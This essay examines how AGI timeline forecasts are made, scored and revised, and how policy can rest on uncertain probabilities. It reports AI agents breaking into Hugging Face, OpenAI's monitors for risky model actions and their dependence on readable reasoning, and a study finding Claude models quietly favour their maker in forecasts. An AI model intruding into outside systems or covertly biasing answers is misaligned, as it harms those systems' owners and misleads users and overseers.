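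A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. Each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score.

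Narayanan and Kapoor think people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which would raise the estimates. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want governments to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. One reader objected that uncertainty means the estimates could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but they have no better evidence for this than others have for their estimates.

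### What carries over to transformative AI

Researchers' credences in transformative AI by a given date usually lie between 10% and 90%, so the problem with tiny probabilities mostly doesn't apply. The example of Anna and Ben shows that an error of 20 percentage points becomes visible after a few dozen questions, but it is hard to find that many questions that are similar enough.

Researchers have few past cases from which to estimate the probability of transformative AI, since only two or three changes in history are as large as the one in Karnofsky's definition. They have more cases for estimating whether current architectures will lead to it, because one AI design has replaced another several times. But the estimate depends on which cases they choose, far more than an insurer's estimate depends on which drivers it chooses. When Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for a new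 paradigm, a different choice of cases can change the result from months to decades.

Existing theories about AI are weak. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates based on the human brain's computing power far more tenuous than asteroid models. In the best-known example, Cotra greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, adds that no independent team has systematically tried to reproduce these models or find errors in them.

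Forecasts of transformative AI have a large advantage over forecasts of extinction because people can check the steps along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They think someone who has correctly predicted earlier AI milestones is likely to do well on later ones, and that such forecasts have a role in policy.

However, the steps that are easiest to check may have little to do with transformation. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, but only because Metaculus will decide the question by how well AI does on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They don't think exam results can predict whether AI will replace workers. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated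 on long, vague ones.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a target for chip companies, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of AGI by 2030 may bring AGI sooner by attracting investment, or delay it by alarming governments into slowing AI down. If it causes a delay, the forecaster will look wrong even if the reasoning was good. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts avoid part of this problem by assuming that nobody slows AI down, but that makes them harder to check if somebody does.

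### In defence of uncertain probabilities

Alexander has often argued with people who object to assigning a probability to an event that cannot be repeated. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he prefers numbers to words for much the same reason as Kent did. A space agency might act differently depending on whether the chance of a landing on Mars by 2050 was 5% or 25%, and "very unlikely" could mean either.

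He also argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much its author knows. Someone would give a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin, and also to a coin they suspect is biased if they have no idea in which direction. The number describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and anyone who wants to know what it is based on can ask.

Two researchers who both give LLMs a 50% chance of becoming AGI could give very different estimates after one more year of evidence, because one may hold the 50% more firmly than the other. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, with every possible bias equally likely. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50% for both. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50% for the fair coin, but 11/12, or about 92%, for the other.

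Alexander argues that such numbers are worth having mainly because some people are good at producing them. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, and rounding the figure to 20% would make it less accurate. If someone insists that these are not real probabilities, he is willing to call them "shmrobabilities", as long as people keep using them in the same way.

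He goes too far when he says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. The same rule would give 50% each to LLMs bringing AGI before 2035, something else doing so first, and no AGI by then, which adds up to 150%. But this matters little, since he thinks everyone knows something relevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander. They accept probabilities for unique events in principle, and object only to governments relying on these particular ones. The remaining dispute is whether skill at forecasting impeachments and elections carries over to AI. Samotsvety's record can't settle that, because it comes from other kinds of question. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for long-term and unprecedented events can be useful for policy too. She worked for Metaculus, which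 publishes such forecasts.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends asking experts to express their uncertainty in other ways as well as giving probabilities. For example, a forecaster could say how far a year of disappointing models would lower her estimate, which would distinguish the two coins.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

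People have long been wrong about the future of technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed.

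Researchers recently began keeping more careful records of forecasts. The 2022 tournament also included short-term questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 169 participants' forecasts with the results on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress. LLMs scored much higher than either group expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

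Narayanan and Kapoor say that if anyone's estimates of AI risk deserve trust, the superforecasters' do. They rely on research from other fields in which trained forecasters did better than specialists, but the specialists did better on the AI questions with known answers.

Experts underestimated AI progress again in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

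The test was too small to be good evidence of a five-year error. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving four more problems is a real improvement, but it hardly amounts to five years of progress.

High scores may also overstate ability. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Some of the forecasters' error on that test may therefore have come from misjudging how much test material would end up in the training data, rather than what LLMs would be able to do.

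Forecasts that people volunteer in public have tended to err in the opposite direction, overestimating AI. Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, collects such forecasts every year and grades the old ones. Of the 11 forecasts for 2025 that she graded, eight were overestimates, one was an underestimate, one was partly right and one was right. The table lists six of the 11.

| Forecast about 2025 | Result | Error |
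|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | Mostly false | Too optimistic about AI |
| Aidan McLau: 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | None did | Too optimistic |
| A commentator: AI will score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | The best score was 37.2% | Too optimistic |
| Another commentator: with six more months of improvement, the AI agent Manus will replace half of all white-collar jobs | It did not | Too optimistic |
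| Taylor herself, in 2023: LLMs will probably still fail at a certain word puzzle or at something similar that people find easy | Reasoning models did better than she expected | Too pessimistic |
| Gary Marcus: no system will manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks | Correct | None |

Taylor warns that people who make bold predictions about the next year are more likely to be enthusiasts, so her list is not a fair sample. McLau's forecast shouldn't count as much of a failure, since forecasts given a 60% chance should fail 40% of the time. Grading can also be contentious. Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. Taylor marked this false and rejected the number of lines as a measure, but a reader thought Amodei might have meant exactly the number of lines.

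Panels that had to answer every question underestimated AI's test scores, while volunteers overestimated what AI would do in the world. These errors are compatible, because AI can pass tests years before it replaces workers. The forecast for Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, since it overestimated a test score. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so the panels' low forecasts of test scores are only a weak reason to expect it earlier than the panels do.

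*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it gives dated events in order. But its central prediction, an AI that outdoes the best engineers at any coding task, had a median date of about 2028 when the scenario was published, so late 2026 is too early to judge it. Even if the early predictions have been accurate so far, that wouldn't show that the later ones are right, because someone can expect the early events and still doubt what follows. In Taylor's collection, for example, Matthew Barnett expects the scenario to look roughly correct until around 2029, yet doubts that American economic growth will exceed 15% in any year before 2030.

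### When people change their minds

As a group, the forecasters FutureSearch tracks moved their dates earlier, then later, then earlier again between 2023 and 2026. These shifts could be a sensible response to changing evidence, or they could mean that nobody had a firm basis for a date.

A consistent forecaster cannot know in advance which way she will revise. If Priya were sure that next month's news would raise her credence from 40% to 50%, it should be 50% already. Her credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, which limits how much she should expect to move. If her first credence is p, and she keeps revising it until she knows whether the event has happened, then

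expected sum of squared revisions = p(1 − p).

This is because each revision is zero on average, so its expected square equals the expected increase in her squared credence. Her squared credence starts at p² and ends at 1 with probability p, or at 0 otherwise, so its expected total increase is p − p².

Greenblatt's numbers can be tested in this way. For full automation of AI research and development by about the end of 2028, he gave 25% in February 2025, 15% at the start of 2026 and 26% in April 2026. The squared revisions add up to 0.10² + 0.11² ≈ 0.022. Starting from 25%, the total expected by the end of 2028 is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. After nearly a third of the time, his total was about an eighth of that. He changed direction, but his revisions were not suspiciously large. Going from 25% to 60% and back would have given 0.245, more than the expected total, though misleading evidence can lead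 even a good forecaster to do this.

Median dates can make a small change of mind look large. In 2022, Cotra estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and about 60% by 2050, a rise of only about one percentage point a year. If she had lowered all her probabilities by just five points, her median would have moved from 2040 to about 2045.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can also move later in a predictable way without the forecaster having made a mistake. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 4% chance of arriving each year. Their median is then 17 years away, and if AGI hasn't arrived a year later, their median will still be 17 years away. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years in the future no matter when they made the forecast. Often this was foolish, but an honest forecaster who had learned nothing new would do the same.

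More worryingly, opinion changed a lot while measured progress stayed steady. Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Epoch AI's index of model performance has risen steadily since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, two to three times as fast as before. GPT-5 was exactly on this trend in August 2025, but the public thought it was a flop. That October, Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to take another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

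Part of this was mood, since anyone relying on the trend had little reason to become gloomier in 2025 or more excited that December. But steady progress can also suddenly change what AI is useful for. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 98% of the time, it completes the task 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time, and delegating it starts to make sense. Someone who didn't know when agents would become reliable enough to use did learn something in December, even though the index had risen no faster than before.

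In 2025, many people in the industry said that AI could not do significant jobs without continual learning or another major design change. As far as Wiblin can tell, agents became useful just through more computing power, data and reinforcement learning, with no progress on any of these supposed requirements. This is a good reason to give LLMs more credence than in October 2025, but it does not show that they can also do the messier work that Wiblin says they still struggle with.

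Sarma and colleagues call the revisions "healthy signs" that forecasters are responding to evidence. They consider specific dates unreliable, but they see a robust signal in the general shift since 2020 from mid-century to the 2030s, partly because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all moved the same way. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they also warn, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same mistakes.

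### Whose judgement to rely on

In 2023, many leading AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. In response, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the world to take the experts' warnings seriously. Fisher and Severini argue that he presented a divided profession as if it had one view. They also think AI researchers' technical knowledge is less relevant than it appears, because predicting whether AI will transform society depends on beliefs about how technologies develop over decades and how societies respond, and computer scientists have no special training in either.

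They give the example of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that every technology eventually stops improving but expects a better one to take over each time, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. People who expect a new paradigm soon after LLMs stall are making a similar assumption, which is more about history than about neural networks. AI researchers' opinions should count for more on technical questions, such as whether an LLM can learn linear algebra from a textbook. So expertise in AI is probably most useful for judging what an architecture can do, and less useful for predicting when it will change the economy.

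Fisher and Severini want other kinds of experts in the debate, such as historians. Historians might notice weak analogies, but they have no record of predicting AI either. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem with the groups that people already consult. AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters know how to forecast, but there is no established way to decide how much weight to give each group. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply poll researchers and publish the average. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

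Some people now put these questions to LLMs, whose answers have biases too. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, showed several models a tweet in which Marcus argued that LLMs are not the way to AGI. They asked for the probability that any company would reach AGI using LLMs, and varied only which of six AI companies the tweet tagged, which should have made no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged Anthropic, which makes them, than when it tagged another company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly lower probabilities when the tweet tagged Google. OpenAI's models showed no such bias.

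The company's influence was mostly absent from the models' written reasoning, so a user would have had no way to notice it. The biases across the whole set of tests were often small, and Betley and colleagues warn against using these biases to rank models, partly because the team developed most of the tests on Claude. OpenAI's models showed no bias, but this may only mean that they don't favour their maker. The experiment also can't show which probability was closest to the truth.

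There is reason to be careful with forecasts that LLMs helped to write. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote most of the first draft of RAND's review, and Sarma and colleagues directed, checked and revised it. They disclose this, and nobody has shown that it affected their conclusions. But they also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made those three models.

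## How possibility and probability are used in policy arguments

Governments must decide what to do about AI before anyone knows whose forecast is right. They can use the same rule as the town with its flood wall, which is to act if the probability of a harm, multiplied by the amount of harm that acting would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting:

p × H > c, or p > c/H.

H is the harm that a particular measure would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. Each measure therefore has its own threshold, c/H, so the same forecast can justify one measure but not another.

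Suppose, using invented figures, that transformative AI would do £200 billion of damage to an unprepared country if it arrived before 2035. The government is considering a scheme that would require AI companies to report dangerous test results to officials. It would cost £100 million and prevent 2% of the damage. The government could also limit the size of training runs, which would cost £20 billion in lost growth and prevent half of the damage.

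| Measure | Cost | Harm avoided if transformative AI arrives | Threshold | Average harm avoided at 5% | Average harm avoided at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting scheme | £0.1 billion | £4 billion | 2.5% | £0.2 billion | £2 billion |
| Limit on training runs | £20 billion | £100 billion | 20% | £5 billion | £50 billion |

Someone who puts the chance at 5% should support the reporting scheme but not the limit, while someone who puts it at 50% should support both. The probability needed to justify either policy is lower if the government would pay extra to avoid a disaster the country could not recover from.

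### What a bare possibility can support

The claim that transformative AI could arrive before 2035 does not by itself justify any spending, because in some senses of "could" it is true even if the probability is one in a billion. At that probability, even the reporting scheme would waste money. But justifying a cheap measure only requires the further claim that the probability is above some low threshold, such as 2.5%, and few forecasters would dispute that.

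Monitoring can also help the government estimate the probability. Suppose the government puts it at 15%, which is too low to justify the limit. A £100 million research programme would show within a year whether the right figure is 5% or 25%, and the government thinks these equally likely. If it is 25%, the government introduces the limit and gains £5 billion on average (0.25 × £100 billion − £20 billion). If it is 5%, the government does nothing. The programme is therefore worth £2.5 billion on average, 25 times its cost, provided that the limit would work just as well a year later.

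A government also needs little evidence to justify preparations it can reverse, such as drafting emergency powers or training inspectors, because it can stop paying for them if the danger recedes. To justify limiting training runs or banning a line of research, it needs an estimate of the probability. The estimate can be a range if all of it falls on one side of the threshold for acting. If the threshold is 20%, a range of 30–60% is precise enough to act on, but 10–60% is not.

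### An argument from 1%

One philosopher has offered a deliberately minimal argument for taking AI risk seriously:

1. Nothing in principle stops people from building superintelligence, so it is only a matter of time.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
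4. Even a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk.
5. People should not neglect such risks, so AI calls for urgent research and precautions.

The argument depends on how step 2 gets from a lack of confidence to a probability. If being confident means having a credence of at least 99%, then anyone who is not confident that superintelligence is over a decade away must give it more than a 1% chance of arriving within a decade. But if "nobody can be confident" means only that nobody has proved superintelligence is that far away, it doesn't imply any particular probability. The philosopher clearly intends a probability, and stresses that giving something a 1% chance is very different from predicting it.

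An AI researcher replied that the starting probability of AGI arriving in any particular decade should be far below 1%, and that there is very little evidence to justify raising it. The researcher argued that LLMs cannot work out which abilities they lack and learn them efficiently, so their progress is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. The researcher also cited Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against overrating the Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. The design was a huge advance, but the first general-purpose electronic computer was still a century away.

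The philosopher answered that people in 1843 could have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still allowed a 1% chance of rapid progress. Another commenter started from a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. The commenter divided that by five to be cautious about the next decade, and thought the resulting 0.5% was still worth worrying about.

The main disagreement is about how sure anyone can be that LLMs are a dead end. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if LLMs are on the route to it, and no chance if they aren't. To put the overall probability below 1%, a sceptic must be more than 95% sure that LLMs are a dead end, because 20% of 5% is 1%. To put it below 0.1%, they must be more than 99.5% sure. The researcher cited AAAI's finding that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would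 succeed, but people who call something "unlikely" are rarely 99.5% sure that it won't happen.

The researcher also argued that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist. This is an objection to H rather than p, because precautions that achieve nothing are not worth taking at any probability. It is reasonable against some research projects but much weaker against measures that apply to systems already in use.

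A third commenter put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 lives, not counting future generations. A risk of that size would justify some research but would hardly be an emergency.

At the other extreme, the rule is less useful when the stakes are very high. If H includes the survival of humanity, c/H is tiny for almost any measure that would help, and even a 1% chance could justify enormous costs. But the same chance could justify either limiting AI development or racing to finish before a more reckless rival, depending on which would reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting development would increase the risk. The case for a policy then depends less on the probability of superintelligence than on whether the policy would work.

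### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord warns that ministers may make two mistakes when experts are uncertain. The first is to choose whichever credible date for transformative AI suits them. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts find that credible too. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to resolve. Ord expects that to happen only once the events have begun, when governments can respond only hurriedly and bluntly. The research programme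 in the example above would be useless if its answer came that late.

Planning for the single most likely period can be nearly as bad. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of transformative AI arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A plan based on arrival in the next term would therefore have a 65% chance of being wrong.

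Ord recommends hedging by putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments do too little of this, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety do too much of it and neglect projects that take years to have an effect. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still the best choice if, without that risk, it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. Under the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord uses, which has a median four years away, the book would have to do more than twice as much good.

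One commenter on *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at an early arrival of transformative AI to remain useful if it arrives late, but thinks work aimed at a late arrival would be less useful if it arrives early. If so, preparing for both would involve less of a trade-off than it seems. The exception is work tailored to today's companies and AI designs. Ord notes that transformers and LLMs did not exist nine years ago, and that the core technologies of AI could change as much again by 2035.

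Other writers want policies that do not depend on forecasts, but they disagree about which ones. *Enough about AI timelines* recommends campaigning for a pause in AI development, because a pause makes sense however soon powerful AI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. These policies would build what they call resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Examples are protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and helping people who defend computer systems use AI.

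A pause is robust to different dates, but not to different probabilities. If transformative AI never comes, the pause will have cost a great deal for nothing, apart from any ordinary harms it prevented. A resilience measure also has a benefit, b, whether or not transformative AI arrives, so its threshold becomes

p > (c − b)/H.

If better security for hospital computers costs £300 million and prevents £350 million in losses to ordinary criminals, the threshold is below zero, and the government should pay for it even if the probability of transformative AI is zero. This is a strong case for starting with resilience but a weaker one for stopping there, because a society cannot recover from every disaster. Deciding that resilience is enough requires judging either that unrecoverable disasters are improbable, which is a forecast, or that nothing else would prevent them.

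### Two official reports

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a summit of governments commissioned. The report describes an "evidence dilemma". As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting without enough evidence carries risks. Governments may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary if they act early, or be unprepared if they wait.

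The law firm Wiggin quotes the forecast that it is "plausible" that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. These three cases cover almost everything that could happen, and the quoted passage gives no probabilities for them. The forecast can therefore support measures that make sense in all three cases, but it can't help a government choose between measures that suit only one. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the experts make no specific policy recommendations.

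The decision rule limits the dilemma mostly to measures whose thresholds fall within the range of probabilities that informed people hold, as a threshold of 20% does. The reporting scheme has a threshold of 2.5%, so it presents hardly any dilemma.

California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy argues that governments need not wait for a disaster before acting. It gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose damage people could predict without seeing one explode. The governor commissioned the report after vetoing a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. The report argues that inaction would be extremely harmful if those who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but says that it is uncertain whether they are.

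The nuclear comparison is limited because physicists had a theory that predicted the size of the explosion, and AI forecasters have no such theory. The statement about extreme risks is also conditional, so it doesn't give a probability that they are real. However, the main recommendations are openness about safety practices, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. These are fairly cheap and produce evidence, so a conditional warning is enough to support them, though it would not have been enough to support a ban.

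### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at this level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring Astra for risky actions, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the rules required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

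"Cannot rule out" was far more informative here than in OpenAI's 2018 statement about near-term AGI, because the company had tests that could have ruled the danger out. It had evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for dangerous cyber capabilities and placed it one level lower, at "High", so its failure to clear Astra was evidence about Astra's own capabilities. OpenAI had published the first version of its rules in December 2023, so its staff did not have to agree on a probability in August before taking precautions.

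The precautions delayed training and increased the use of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. The company was responding both to the Astra results and to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

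On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The first warning had been justified, but one correct warning does not show how often such warnings are false. The rule deliberately accepts some false alarms to avoid missing a real danger. Developers took a similar approach in 2025, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when they added safeguards to models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

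If a company takes precautions unless its own tests rule out a danger, it has a financial incentive to conclude that they do, because it pays for the precautions. No existing test can rule out that a successor to today's LLMs will be transformative by 2035, so a similar rule for that possibility would always require precautions.

### Calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development, according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026).

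"A real risk" could mean 5% or 50%, but the letter's request is modest enough that the difference may not matter. Developing ways to verify and enforce a slowdown is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and a government that never used them would lose only what it spent preparing. Justifying a slowdown itself would take a higher probability. Wiblin, who declined to sign a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause, now thinks the benefits of slowing down nearly outweigh the downsides. He says Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis all want the world to be able to pause together if future evidence supports it. Most of the disagreement is about how much evidence would be enough.

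The US government had already taken the opposite position. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe President Trump's executive orders as prioritizing the removal of barriers over new restrictions. They also quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend.) Like the decision rule, this compares the expected harm of two policies, but the quoted sentence gives no probability or amount of harm for either, so someone who wanted to slow down could make the opposite claim with equal support.

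After the Hugging Face incident, members of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records. These steps gather information with little burden, so officials who think catastrophe is very unlikely could support them without accepting anything in the letter.

### What national security professionals think

Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people with experience in national security, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Of the respondents, 80% expected "AGI-like" systems, defined as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2035. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Respondents may have pictured quite different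 events, from one program escaping its test environment to humanity losing control for good.

Unlike most AI surveys, this one also covered how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. This question is about the threshold, c/H, rather than the forecast. Of the respondents, 35% chose less than 1%, 26% chose 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to choose. Two officials with the same forecast could therefore want opposite policies if their thresholds differ.

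The foreword overstates the result when it claims that a majority of respondents already put the risk at or above the level they find acceptable. The figure is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people, who make up 31% of the sample. It also includes people who chose the same range for both answers, some of whom may think the risk is just below their limit. Only 45% of the 56, about 25 people, clearly put the risk above their limit.

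Respondents also did not agree that AI development should slow down. When they weighed speed against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. These answers are consistent with high estimates of risk, because someone may think a catastrophe is fairly likely but doubt that the United States would prevent it by slowing down.

Respondents agreed much more about particular prohibitions. Almost all (96%) said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% said that AI should not be able to start military action that could escalate a conflict between states. People can support these rules whether they expect AGI in 2028 or never, and whatever its architecture. One respondent wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not useful ideas for policymaking at all. That is true of rules about nuclear launches, but the ideas are useful for deciding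 whether to limit training runs.

The sample is not representative. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and warn that people who see AI as an important issue may be over-represented. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

### When the architecture matters

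OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what a model can do, so it would apply equally to an LLM and to the kind of system LeCun wants to build. Some laws instead rely on signs of capability that are easier to measure but can become unreliable when the technology changes.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Such a threshold is simple to apply before anyone has tested the model. It works as long as models trained with more compute are more capable, which has been roughly true of LLMs.

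Even without a new architecture, a fixed threshold for training compute gradually covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. A new design that learned from much less data could reduce training compute by the same amount at once. Reasoning at run time further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the compute it uses doesn't count as training compute.

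The definition of a general-purpose model raises a similar problem. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Every LLM trained with that much compute qualifies, but a world model that controlled robots and produced none of these outputs might not, however capable it was. The Commission can adapt by changing the 10²⁵ threshold or designating models that fall below it, but it would first have to notice the new design.

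Safety methods also differ in how much they depend on the architecture. Keeping a model in an isolated environment without internet access should work about equally well for any design. OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. Engineers would have to retrain these detectors for another neural network, and perhaps redesign them. Its monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which a recurrent model might not provide. A government that required this kind of monitoring would be relying on LLMs remaining the leading design, or on developers keeping later systems readable.

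For a measure that works only on LLMs, p should be the joint credence that transformative AI arrives by the date and that LLMs are the route. Suppose the limit on training runs, which has a threshold of 20%, would prevent no harm from other designs. If an official thinks transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving before 2035, and a 65% chance of coming from LLMs if it does, her joint credence is about 16%. She should oppose the limit, though she should support one that worked equally well on every design. She should support the reporting scheme in either case, because 16% and 25% are both above its threshold of 2.5%.

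### From "LLMs will not get there" to "no action is needed"

Some critics argue that LLMs can never become AGI, so AGI is far away and nobody needs to worry about it yet. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander grants the premise for the sake of argument but says it doesn't follow that AGI is far away, because a new paradigm could arrive within a few years, as his version of Lindy's law suggests.

In the example based on Greenblatt's 65%, other approaches had a 17.5% chance of bringing AGI before 2035, and there was a 50% chance of no AGI by then. If someone with those credences learned that LLMs would not get there by 2035, their probability of AGI by then would fall from 50% to 17.5/(17.5 + 50), or 26%. That large drop should matter a great deal to an investor in LLMs. But if AGI would do the damage described in the example, a 26% chance is still enough to justify both the reporting scheme and a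 limit that covered every design.

A critic can defend the conclusion by arguing that other approaches are also very unlikely to succeed by then. Someone who gave them a 1% chance would be right to reject both measures, given the hypothetical costs. But the critic would need evidence about those approaches, beyond the faults of LLMs. LeCun, for example, is trying to build an alternative to LLMs because he thinks one can work.

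The conclusion also leaves out harm from AI that falls short of AGI. OpenAI's finding that Astra could break into well-protected systems holds whether or not Astra, or any later LLM, becomes transformative. Rules about cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI in military command are worth considering even if AI progress stops now.

The critics' premise does weaken the case for measures whose only purpose is to stop LLMs from becoming superintelligent. If LLMs can't become superintelligent, a treaty that capped their training but didn't restrict other research would impose all its burdens without helping to prevent superintelligence. It might also do harm by encouraging companies to move sooner to designs that nobody yet knows how to monitor.
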